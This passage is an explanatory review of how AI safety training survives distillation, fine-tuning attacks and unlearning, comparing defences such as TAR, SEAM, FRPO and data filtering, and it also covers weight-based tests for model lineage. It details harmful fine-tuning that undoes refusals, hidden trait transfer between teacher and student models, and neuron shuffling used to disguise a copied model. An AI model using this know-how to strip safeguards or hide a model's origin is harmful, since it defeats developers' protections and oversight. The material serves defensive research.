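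Filtering the data may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it peaked at an intermediate LoRA size and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find the effect under full fine-tuning, in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Nief and colleagues mostly used chat models with 4 to 7 billion weights, so the two results may not conflict.

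Weakened refusals can pass to students too. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusal in two teachers by altering their internal signals, and collected their answers to harmless prompts only. They trained students on those answers and compared them with students of the unaltered teachers. Their transfer ratio is

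τ = (altered teacher's student − normal teacher's student) / (altered teacher − normal teacher)

where each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded. With the strongest alteration, Qwen2.5-7B gave τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61. Llama-2-7B gave 0.32, but the student stayed safe until the teacher was badly compromised. When harmful requests succeeded against the Llama teacher 45% of the time, they succeeded against its student only 5% of the time. These experiments don't show that a safe teacher can make an unsafe student refuse by the same route.

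The effect can last for several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of students, each on data from the one before. Of the seven traits tested, those that reached the first student mostly faded slowly or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation can also make the removal of an ability more durable, because a student need not acquire abilities that its teacher has stopped showing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous ability. They trained another model, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained both the bilingual model and a student with random starting weights to match the oracle's outputs almost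 perfectly. When all three models were given up to 500 steps of Korean training, the bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean, while the student learned about as slowly as the oracle. Two models can therefore have nearly identical outputs but very different amounts of hidden ability in their weights.

Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability in a teacher model, then distilled that model into a randomly initialized student. This student also resisted relearning much better than the unlearned teacher, in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the removed material. The researchers found the same result when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning method had damaged the teacher's other skills or left more of the unwanted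 ability in place.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

W = (1 − α)W_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α makes the removal more durable and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on filtered data at 60% to 80% of the computing cost, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

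The advantage was smaller on a more realistic test, removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its pre-training did.

This fits with the losses in ordinary distillation. A student that starts from random weights is unlikely to acquire a behavior or ability that the teacher's outputs don't show. Developers therefore have to include prompts that trigger any refusal they want to pass on, and suppress any ability they don't want the student to learn in the teacher before distillation.

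### Unauthorised distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. A competitor can also distil a model through a commercial service, without the developer's permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

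Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Its statement includes no safety tests of the resulting models, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. But the claim is plausible because the laboratories reportedly collected mainly examples of coding, reasoning and tool use, and such prompts would rarely trigger a refusal to help with a weapon. In any case, a student model would not inherit filters that run outside Claude's weights.

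A distiller can also add its own restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A student may learn from several versions of its teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

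In June 2026 Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). The same month, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google's usage policies also ban distillation.

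### Successors trained from scratch

A successor that starts from random weights contains no part of D. Its developers can reuse the old safety data, graders and written policies, but they have to apply the penalty again, and the penalty may not work as well. For example, a grader built for a weaker model's answers may score a stronger model's answers incorrectly. If developers instead train the successor on the old model's answers, it can inherit only what distillation transfers.

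The persistence score can mislead when applied to a replacement model. Suppose a penalty cut the old model's rate of harmful answers from 40% to 2%, and the successor's rate fell from 70% to 3% during its own safety training. The formula gives (40 − 3)/(40 − 2) = 0.97, although nothing persisted from the old model and the successor's training accounts for the whole reduction. A better comparison includes the successor's rates before and after its own penalty, on the prompts used for the old model, along with a measure of ability.

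A successor model can also lose a restriction without anyone deciding to remove it. If the old model's developers penalised some rare behaviour and the new team leaves out both the training examples and the test for it, the behaviour may return unnoticed under the same product name.

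## Training methods that make a penalty harder to erase

Developers who release a model's weights can't control what other people do with them, but they can train the model in ways meant to resist later changes. Some methods protect the model's refusals to answer dangerous questions, although it could still answer them. Others aim to leave the model without the dangerous knowledge, so that it can't give a useful answer even if it complies.

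### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it mainly to hazardous knowledge. They first scramble the model's internal signals for hazardous text, which makes it answer such questions badly. Then they repeat these steps 750 times:

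1. Fine-tune a temporary copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy handles hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping performance on harmless text.

In symbols, training minimises

λ₁ × E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

θ is the original weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. T measures how unsafe the attacked copy is, R measures the loss of ordinary ability, and the two λs set the balance between them. Tracing exactly how the attacked weights depend on the original ones would take too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the originals.

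The choice of T matters. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's training error, it rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell. They got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing would score 25%. The figures after tampering are averages over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last two columns give persistence scores calculated from these averages for TAR and for RMU, an earlier unlearning method.

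| Subject | No safeguard | TAR | TAR after tampering | P for TAR | P for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. This version's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

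### How small changes overturned the result

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model for biology, five times each with different random seeds. The originally reported accuracies fell within the range of their results. But the best run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy, which corresponds to a persistence score below about 0.25.

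An average over many attacks hides this weakness, because an attacker needs only one success. If 25 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and one restores it to 70%, the average is still below 27%. Many of the attacks may also be similar. In an early version of the TAR study, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology model used the same dataset with different settings.

Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason why TAR had seemed strong. When attacks failed, the training error jumped in the first few steps, probably because very large gradients damaged the model. A modest change to the training schedule prevented the jump, and the attack then worked consistently. TAR seems to have made one way of fine-tuning unstable without making the knowledge hard to recover.

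TAR had not removed the hazardous knowledge, either. Fine-tuning on the harmless text on which TAR was designed to preserve performance restored much of the model's accuracy on hazardous biology, even though that text should teach a model nothing about weapons. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test but over 45% when it was questioned in its usual chat format and a person or another model read its full answers. A revised version fixed that problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

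RepNoise, a second defence with similar problems, pushes a model's internal signals for harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs at the two higher learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Training on as few as 100 harmless examples could also bring back much of the harmful behaviour.

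*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap between developers' claims and outside tests across the field. It reports that resistance has been confirmed for only several hundred training steps. TAR's developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but a later version of their paper claims hundreds.

Even the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack, because a step can use a few examples or many. One of the TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues reran took 1,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 64,000 examples in all, counting repeats. The standard attack in the study of SEAM, another defence, took 250 steps with four examples each, or 1,000 in all.

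### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

SEAM tries to make a model useless to anyone who trains it on harmful data. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, arrange the weights so that learning harmful answers damages the model's general ability. Training minimises

U(θ) + αA(θ) + β cos(g_h, g_b)

The vector g_h is the gradient on harmful examples, and g_b is the gradient on harmless ones. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the error on harmless examples by about −η g_h·g_b. If both gradients have length 2, their cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.01, then g_h·g_b is −2 and each step adds about 0.02 to that error.

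The other two terms, U and A, support this trap. U rewards a high error on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. A rewards refusals of harmful prompts, and without it the defended model performed little better than guessing. Changing the angle between two gradients requires second derivatives, which take too much computation to calculate in full for a large model, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at nearby weights. Training still took about three times as long as it did without the cosine term.

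SEAM slightly reduced Llama2-7b's average score on four general tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and its accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics, from 18.8% to 17.3%. To test whether the protection generalised, Wang and colleagues trained a model with SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with data from seven others. The table shows how the result changed with the attacker's learning rate, given as a multiple of the lowest rate.

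| Learning rate | Harm score, undefended | Harm score, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strong attacks ruined the model, as intended. The weakest attack succeeded by the study's own standard, which counts a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10% and its general ability stays above 30%. When the researchers mixed harmful and harmless data, with 20% of it harmful, the defended model's harm score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The defended model's ability was almost unchanged, so SEAM's strong protection in that test did not come from destroying the model.

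Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent when the attacker has a saved copy. Wang and colleagues report that a ruined model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker who kept the downloaded weights can reload them and try gentler settings. The researchers test several attacks adapted to the defence, but leave for later work attacks that optimise for one harmful task while preserving other abilities.

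SEAM may be more useful against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless requests, the defended model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. It also refused fewer safe prompts.

### Looking for flat ground

A penalty may erode quickly because training stopped at weights that score well but have badly behaved neighbours. FRPO, or Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization, looks for a model whose neighbours score well too. Safe EWC, by contrast, protects earlier learning only if the later trainer uses it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, state FRPO's aim as

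maximise over π: (lowest E[r] of any Q with K(Q, π) ≤ ρ) − βK(π, π₀)

In this formula, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and Q is any model that someone might later produce from π. The reward is r, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The parameter ρ limits how far Q's answers may drift from π's on average, and β keeps π near π₀.

Nobody could test every possible Q, but the worst one has a simple form. It gives more probability to the low-scoring answers that π already produces. The developer can therefore estimate the worst case from π's own answers, by maximising

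−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

in place of the average reward. A smaller λ puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the steady model still scores 0.8 but the erratic one scores only about 0.32, so training favours the steady one.

The theory also suggests a value for λ, roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). In the safety experiments, this formula gave a range of 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked best. FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method it modifies.

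Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models to be safe with each method, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals, although Mistral's still fell considerably after the mathematics training. After fine-tuning, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on the mathematics test and the GRPO version scored 55.5%, so the gain did not come from learning less of the new task. General knowledge was also nearly the same.

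A further experiment gives clearer numbers for a learned skill. Training on mathematics raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 56.6% to 73.0% with either method. After LoRA fine-tuning on computer code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model to 64.5%, with almost equal coding scores. The persistence scores are

GRPO: (56.6 − 42.3)/(56.6 − 73.0) = −0.87

FRPO: (56.6 − 64.5)/(56.6 − 73.0) = 0.48

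The negative score means that the GRPO model lost more mathematical ability than the mathematics training had added. The code training presumably also damaged older mathematical ability, so these scores combine both losses.

FRPO's guarantee covers only models within the distance ρ. Sabbaghi and colleagues based that distance on ordinary fine-tuning, where models that moved further tended to lose their helpfulness. An attacker who trains on harmful answers has no reason to stay within it. FRPO is therefore a defence against accidental erosion. The main experiments use harmless data, so there is little evidence so far about whether it also prevents deliberate removal.

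Liu and colleagues look for flatness in the weights themselves, using zeroth-order optimisation. This technique estimates a gradient by measuring the error at two nearby points:

g = v × [f(θ + δv) − f(θ − δv)] / 2δ

The vector v is a random direction, f is the error on safety examples, and δ sets how far the weights are moved along v. If the error is 0.30 at +δv and 0.20 at −δv, with δ = 0.01, the gradient estimate is 5v, and the training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Because the method measures the error only at displaced weights, it tends to find weights where small displacements raise the error very little.

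These estimates are noisy and training with them is slow, so Liu and colleagues use ordinary safety training first and add a few zeroth-order steps at the end. They concentrate these steps on the layers where noise or rounding weakens safety most. The steps added 13% to the training time and left the model's general ability almost unchanged.

The benefit was modest. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct stored both its weights and its internal signals in 4 bits, harmful requests succeeded 25.7% of the time. A hundred steps of ordinary safety training lowered this to 14.7%, and the refinement lowered it further to 12.3%. Ordinary training thus accounted for 11 points of the roughly 13-point drop. But ten zeroth-order steps did better than ten more ordinary ones, so the refinement's gain didn't come only from longer training. The main tests cover quantisation and random noise. Whether the refinement also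 slows the damage from fine-tuning has yet to be shown.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach removes dangerous material from the pre-training text so that the model never learns it. This involves no penalty, so there is no update D to reverse. Calculating a persistence score would require a second model, trained on the unfiltered text, to supply the baseline B₀.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied this idea to knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, its multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the resulting safeguard resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Outside testers have not confirmed a result this strong for any method applied after pre-training. The review is not an independent check, because Kyle O'Brien worked on both papers.

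Filtering also removes harmless text. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 1,000 dangerous documents and discard about 10 million harmless ones. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents. Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct, because a developer may discover them only after a long training run.

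Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can give durable protection when it covers a whole area of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrower scientific topic or a tendency such as toxicity. One attempt at filtering did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering also cannot teach a model to refuse. Some knowledge has both good and bad uses, so a model that knows nothing about attacking computers may be poor at defending them.

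A model that never learned a piece of information can still use it when someone supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer. An open-weight model connected to a search engine might find such texts itself. Some unlearning methods blocked this use of supplied text, but fine-tuning undid them.

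Lee and colleagues distill an unlearned model to try to achieve a similar absence of knowledge without filtering all the original text. Both approaches have an advantage over a trained refusal. An attacker can restore compliance with a small set of harmful questions and answers, but restoring missing expertise requires material that teaches it.

### Is a removable safeguard worth having?

Tamirisa and colleagues treat their method's failures as problems that further training can fix, and report that they could patch particular weaknesses. Qi and colleagues, their critics, agree that a defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker, since it may make attacks harder or prevent a harmless customer from accidentally removing a safeguard. They compare a claim of limited protection to the rating of a safe, which may certify only that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for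 15 minutes. A developer should likewise state which changes a safeguard resists and for how long.

Making an attack more expensive may not deter attackers, because the original cost may be very low. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence makes that ten times as expensive, many attackers can still afford it. Finding suitable training data could be a larger obstacle, but researchers have not established how much it slows an attacker. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built against fine-tuning can also fail when an attacker manipulates a model's prompts or internal signals.

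Providers that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers have more options because they keep the weights. Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was once enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's service. A provider can screen the customer's data, mix in examples of refusals, limit how far the weights move, and retest the model before releasing it. If the model fails, the provider can repair it from an older checkpoint or decline to serve it. Screening alone is unreliable because customers can disguise harmful data, and Casper and colleagues list detecting such data as an open problem.

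### Projecting the update

A provider can also limit the direction of an update. Suppose the columns of a matrix S are perpendicular directions of length 1 on which safety depends. The provider can split a fine-tuning update E into two parts:

E = SSᵀE + (E − SSᵀE)

The first part lies along the safety directions, and the second is perpendicular to them. The provider applies only the second part, so the update doesn't move the model along the safety directions. For example, if E is (3, 4) and safety depends on the first coordinate, the provider applies (0, 4).

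SafeLoRA, a published method of this family, makes the opposite choice. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version, and treats the directions in that difference as safe. If a LoRA update points too far away from these directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection onto them. In the example, it would apply (3, 0). It needs both sets of weights, but no safety data or further training. However, the projection can point the wrong way along a safe direction. In principle, an update of (−3, 4) would become (−3, 0) and move the model straight back towards its unaligned version.

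Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks. The table shows some of the results for each method's most accurate version.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA → SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA → SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 68.5 → 67.8 | 6.9 → 3.2 |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1 → 69.9 | 3.6 → 6.7 |
| Qwen-8B, mathematics | 76.8 → 81.6 | 7.0 → 5.9 |
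| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7 → 75.9 | 5.7 → 9.7 |

SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations and reduced accuracy in 11. When the researchers instead picked the SafeLoRA version with the fewest harmful answers, it was safer than LoRA in 15 of the 16. That comparison gives SafeLoRA an advantage, because they still picked the LoRA version for its accuracy.

All these methods assume that a model can learn the customer's task without using the directions that safety depends on. Springer and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, found that safety depends most strongly on a few directions, so keeping the task separate from them seems possible. Wang and colleagues argue that gradients from harmful and harmless examples can't be separated in an ordinary model, and that this partly explains why harmless fine-tuning damages safety.

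Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They plotted the gradients along the second and third most important dimensions of variation, where the two groups overlapped, but they report a clear difference along the first. SEAM also pushed the two groups apart, so the overlap depends partly on how developers trained the model. The SafeLoRA results suggest that it also depends on the task, since on Qwen-8B the projection improved both accuracy and safety for mathematics training but reduced both for science training.

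Even separable directions would not guarantee safety. An update can shift towards those directions during training, as in Springer and colleagues' theory, or bring the behaviour back in another way, as in Glass and colleagues' experiment. Projection is a reasonable precaution alongside retesting every model, but a poor substitute for it.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Protects | Durability | Cost in ability | Evidence |
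|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Mainly lack of access to knowledge | High on average, low in the worst runs | About 11 points on other subjects | Outside tests overturned the main claim |
| SEAM | Refusal | Good in most reported attacks | About 1 point | Developers' own tests, on small models |
| FRPO | Refusal or a learned skill | Slower loss under harmless fine-tuning | Little | Developers' own tests, mostly without attackers |
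| Zeroth-order refinement | Refusal | Slightly better under rounding and noise | Negligible | Developers' own tests, not on fine-tuning |
| Filtering | Absence of knowledge | Thousands of steps in the best case | Harmless knowledge may go too | Several groups, with mixed results |

Filtering has the best case for an open-weight model whose main danger is specialised knowledge, provided the developer can identify the whole subject and accept losing some harmless material. FRPO is attractive for a refusal that has to survive customers' ordinary fine-tuning, because it requires almost no extra resources, so even a partial benefit would justify using it. SEAM has better results against attackers than TAR and reduces the model's ability much less, but TAR's results also looked strong before outsiders tested them. Hossain and colleagues found that none of seven defences withstood their full set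 of attacks while preserving ability, which is a reason to wait for similar tests of SEAM before relying on it.

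## Establishing descent from the weights

An auditor who has the weights of two models can often tell whether they share an origin, even if neither developer kept records. Because the comparison uses weights rather than behaviour, the auditor can distinguish a renamed copy from a different model that behaves well.

### Why related models stay close

Two developers who train models separately will almost certainly start from different random weights. Training changes the weights a great deal, but their final values still depend on their starting values. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and the training data doesn't determine which neuron learns what. Neuron 12 may respond to dates in one model, while neuron 3,507 does so in another. Fine-tuning starts from this arrangement and is usually far shorter than pre-training, so it barely changes which neuron does what.

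The simplest measure of closeness treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two independent random lists of n numbers that average zero, it is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With a million numbers, the standard deviation is 0.001, so even a similarity of 0.05 is 50 standard deviations from zero and would practically never arise by chance.

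Real relatives usually score much higher than that. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared sampled weights from Mistral-7B and a 4-bit copy and found a similarity of 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent.

### Why the comparison needs a baseline

The calculation for random lists assumes that the numbers are independent and average zero, but some real weights meet neither condition. For example, the scaling factors in a language model's normalisation layers, often called LayerNorm, start at 1 and mostly stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers tend to point in similar directions even when their patterns are unrelated. The lists (1, 0.8, 1, 0.8) and (1, 1, 0.8, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting the average, 0.9, from every entry leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)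 and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), whose similarity is 0.

A public accusation in South Korea rested on this mistake. On 1 January 2026 the head of the start-up Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from its competitor Upstage, came from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. He pointed to a 96.8% similarity in LayerNorm weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage's chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion and presented training logs and checkpoints at a livestreamed briefing the next day, Digital Today reported. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification.

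The accuser then published a correction, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It compares the same weights before and after subtracting each list's average, and adds other models for comparison.

| Pair | Relationship | Raw similarity | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
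| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Microsoft's Phi was closer to GLM than Solar was by the original measure, so a single comparison with Phi would have exposed the problem. Solar's layers were also barely more similar to the corresponding GLM layers (average raw similarity 0.950) than to other GLM layers (0.940). Sionic AI does not conclude that Solar is independent, because LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Still, the known fine-tune kept its parent's LayerNorm pattern almost exactly, and Solar shows no trace of it.

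### A baseline from the model itself

When comparison models are not available, an auditor can make a baseline by shuffling the neurons within each layer of one of the two models. This doesn't change the model's output as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. If the two models started from separate random weights, their neuron orders are unrelated, so the original order should match the other model no better than a shuffled one.

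Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They shuffle the first model T times, measure its similarity to the second model each time, and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p is 0.01 if the real order matches better than every shuffle. For models initialized independently, a value that low occurs 1% of the time, whatever data the developers used. The test therefore has a known false-alarm rate, which a raw similarity score lacks.

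Smaller p-values would need more shuffles, so the researchers also devised a faster version. It pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. It then checks whether paired neurons have the same positions:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in position)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of neurons in the layer. If a layer has four neurons and only the last two have swapped places, the squared differences add up to 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A standard formula converts r to a p-value, and another combines the p-values from all the layers.

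Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was first trained on. Names were a poor guide to descent. The chatbot Vicuna 1.5 had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ when compared with Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 had a p-value of 0.16 because its developers had built it on the first Llama. Comparing outputs was also unreliable, since CodeLlama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than an unrelated model's did.

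As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random initial weights and ran four tests at each of four checkpoints. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. The lowest is significant at the usual 5% level, but one such value among 16 is unremarkable. An accusation that one model descends from another should rest on a much smaller p-value.

A tiny p-value shows only that the models' starting weights were not independent. The Pythia models that turned out to share starting weights would probably also produce a tiny p-value, even though none was a further-trained copy of another.

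### Disguises that leave the output unchanged

Someone who wants to hide a copied model can also shuffle its neurons. The model works exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models, which lowered the models' cosine similarity to their parents by 0.93 to 0.99. Another way to hide a copy is to double the weights that lead into a neuron and halve those that lead out. The two changes cancel in networks whose neurons respond in proportion to positive inputs.

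Shuffling the neurons also defeats the exact tests, so Zhu and colleagues added a test that does not depend on neuron order. In most current language models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". The researchers run text through both models and match each neuron in one model to a neuron in the other, first by the gate signals and then by the up signals. Anyone who moves a neuron has to move both sets of weights together, so the two matchings still agree if the models are related, but agree only by chance if they are not.

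This version of the test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values, and every related pair scored practically zero. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a layer's neurons with twice as many new ones, trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. It also works on models of different sizes, so the researchers could work out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

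Thakur and Khoury instead compute something that the disguises cannot change. They read two matrices from each layer, W_in, which leads into the neurons, and W_out, which leads out, and multiply them. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons, then

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

because Pᵀ reverses the reordering. Rescaling cancels in the same way.

The products still need a baseline, since training gives them a common feature in all models of this type. Their diagonal entries tend to share a sign, usually negative. The method therefore subtracts the average diagonal entry from the diagonal:

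R = M − (tr M / d) I

M is the product, tr M is the sum of its diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. If a two-row product has −3 and −5 on its diagonal, the average is −4, and subtracting it leaves 1 and −1. In small test models, this subtraction cut the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity of R across matched layers. Two models count as related if they score higher than the reference model does with any known independent model.

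The table shows the scores for small language models with 30 million weights.

| Compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| LoRA update merged in | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independent model | 0.003 |

The 21 related pairs scored 0.855 or higher and the 24 unrelated pairs scored 0.004 or lower, so the test made no errors. Among public models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the original, and CodeLlama, which had much more training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same design scored below 0.001.

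The gap is convincing, but seven comparison models are too few to establish a low error rate. Under the method's formula, they can give a p-value no lower than 1/8. The method also works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width, and a determined thief can suppress the signal. In a small test network, an attack that lowered the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and one that pushed it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

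### Scanning public collections

Most model families have no reliable written record of descent. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Nobody has verified the parents listed for the rest.

Downloading and comparing whole models at that scale would be slow, so their tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It samples about half a million numbers from each type of matrix, always at the same positions, so that the samples from two models line up. It then compares four things:

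- how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer;
- the scaling factors and other short lists, such as those in LayerNorm;
- the sampled weights themselves, by cosine similarity;
- the largest singular values of selected matrices, which stay the same if someone reorders the neurons.

The tool uses a statistical model to combine these measures into a probability that the two AI models are related. If a measure is unavailable, the tool fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so that missing data does not count as evidence. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and describes anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 as unresolved.

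Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose developers had documented their origins. It identified the correct parent for all 13 descendants and found no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. Even if the 107 pairs had been independent, zero errors would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

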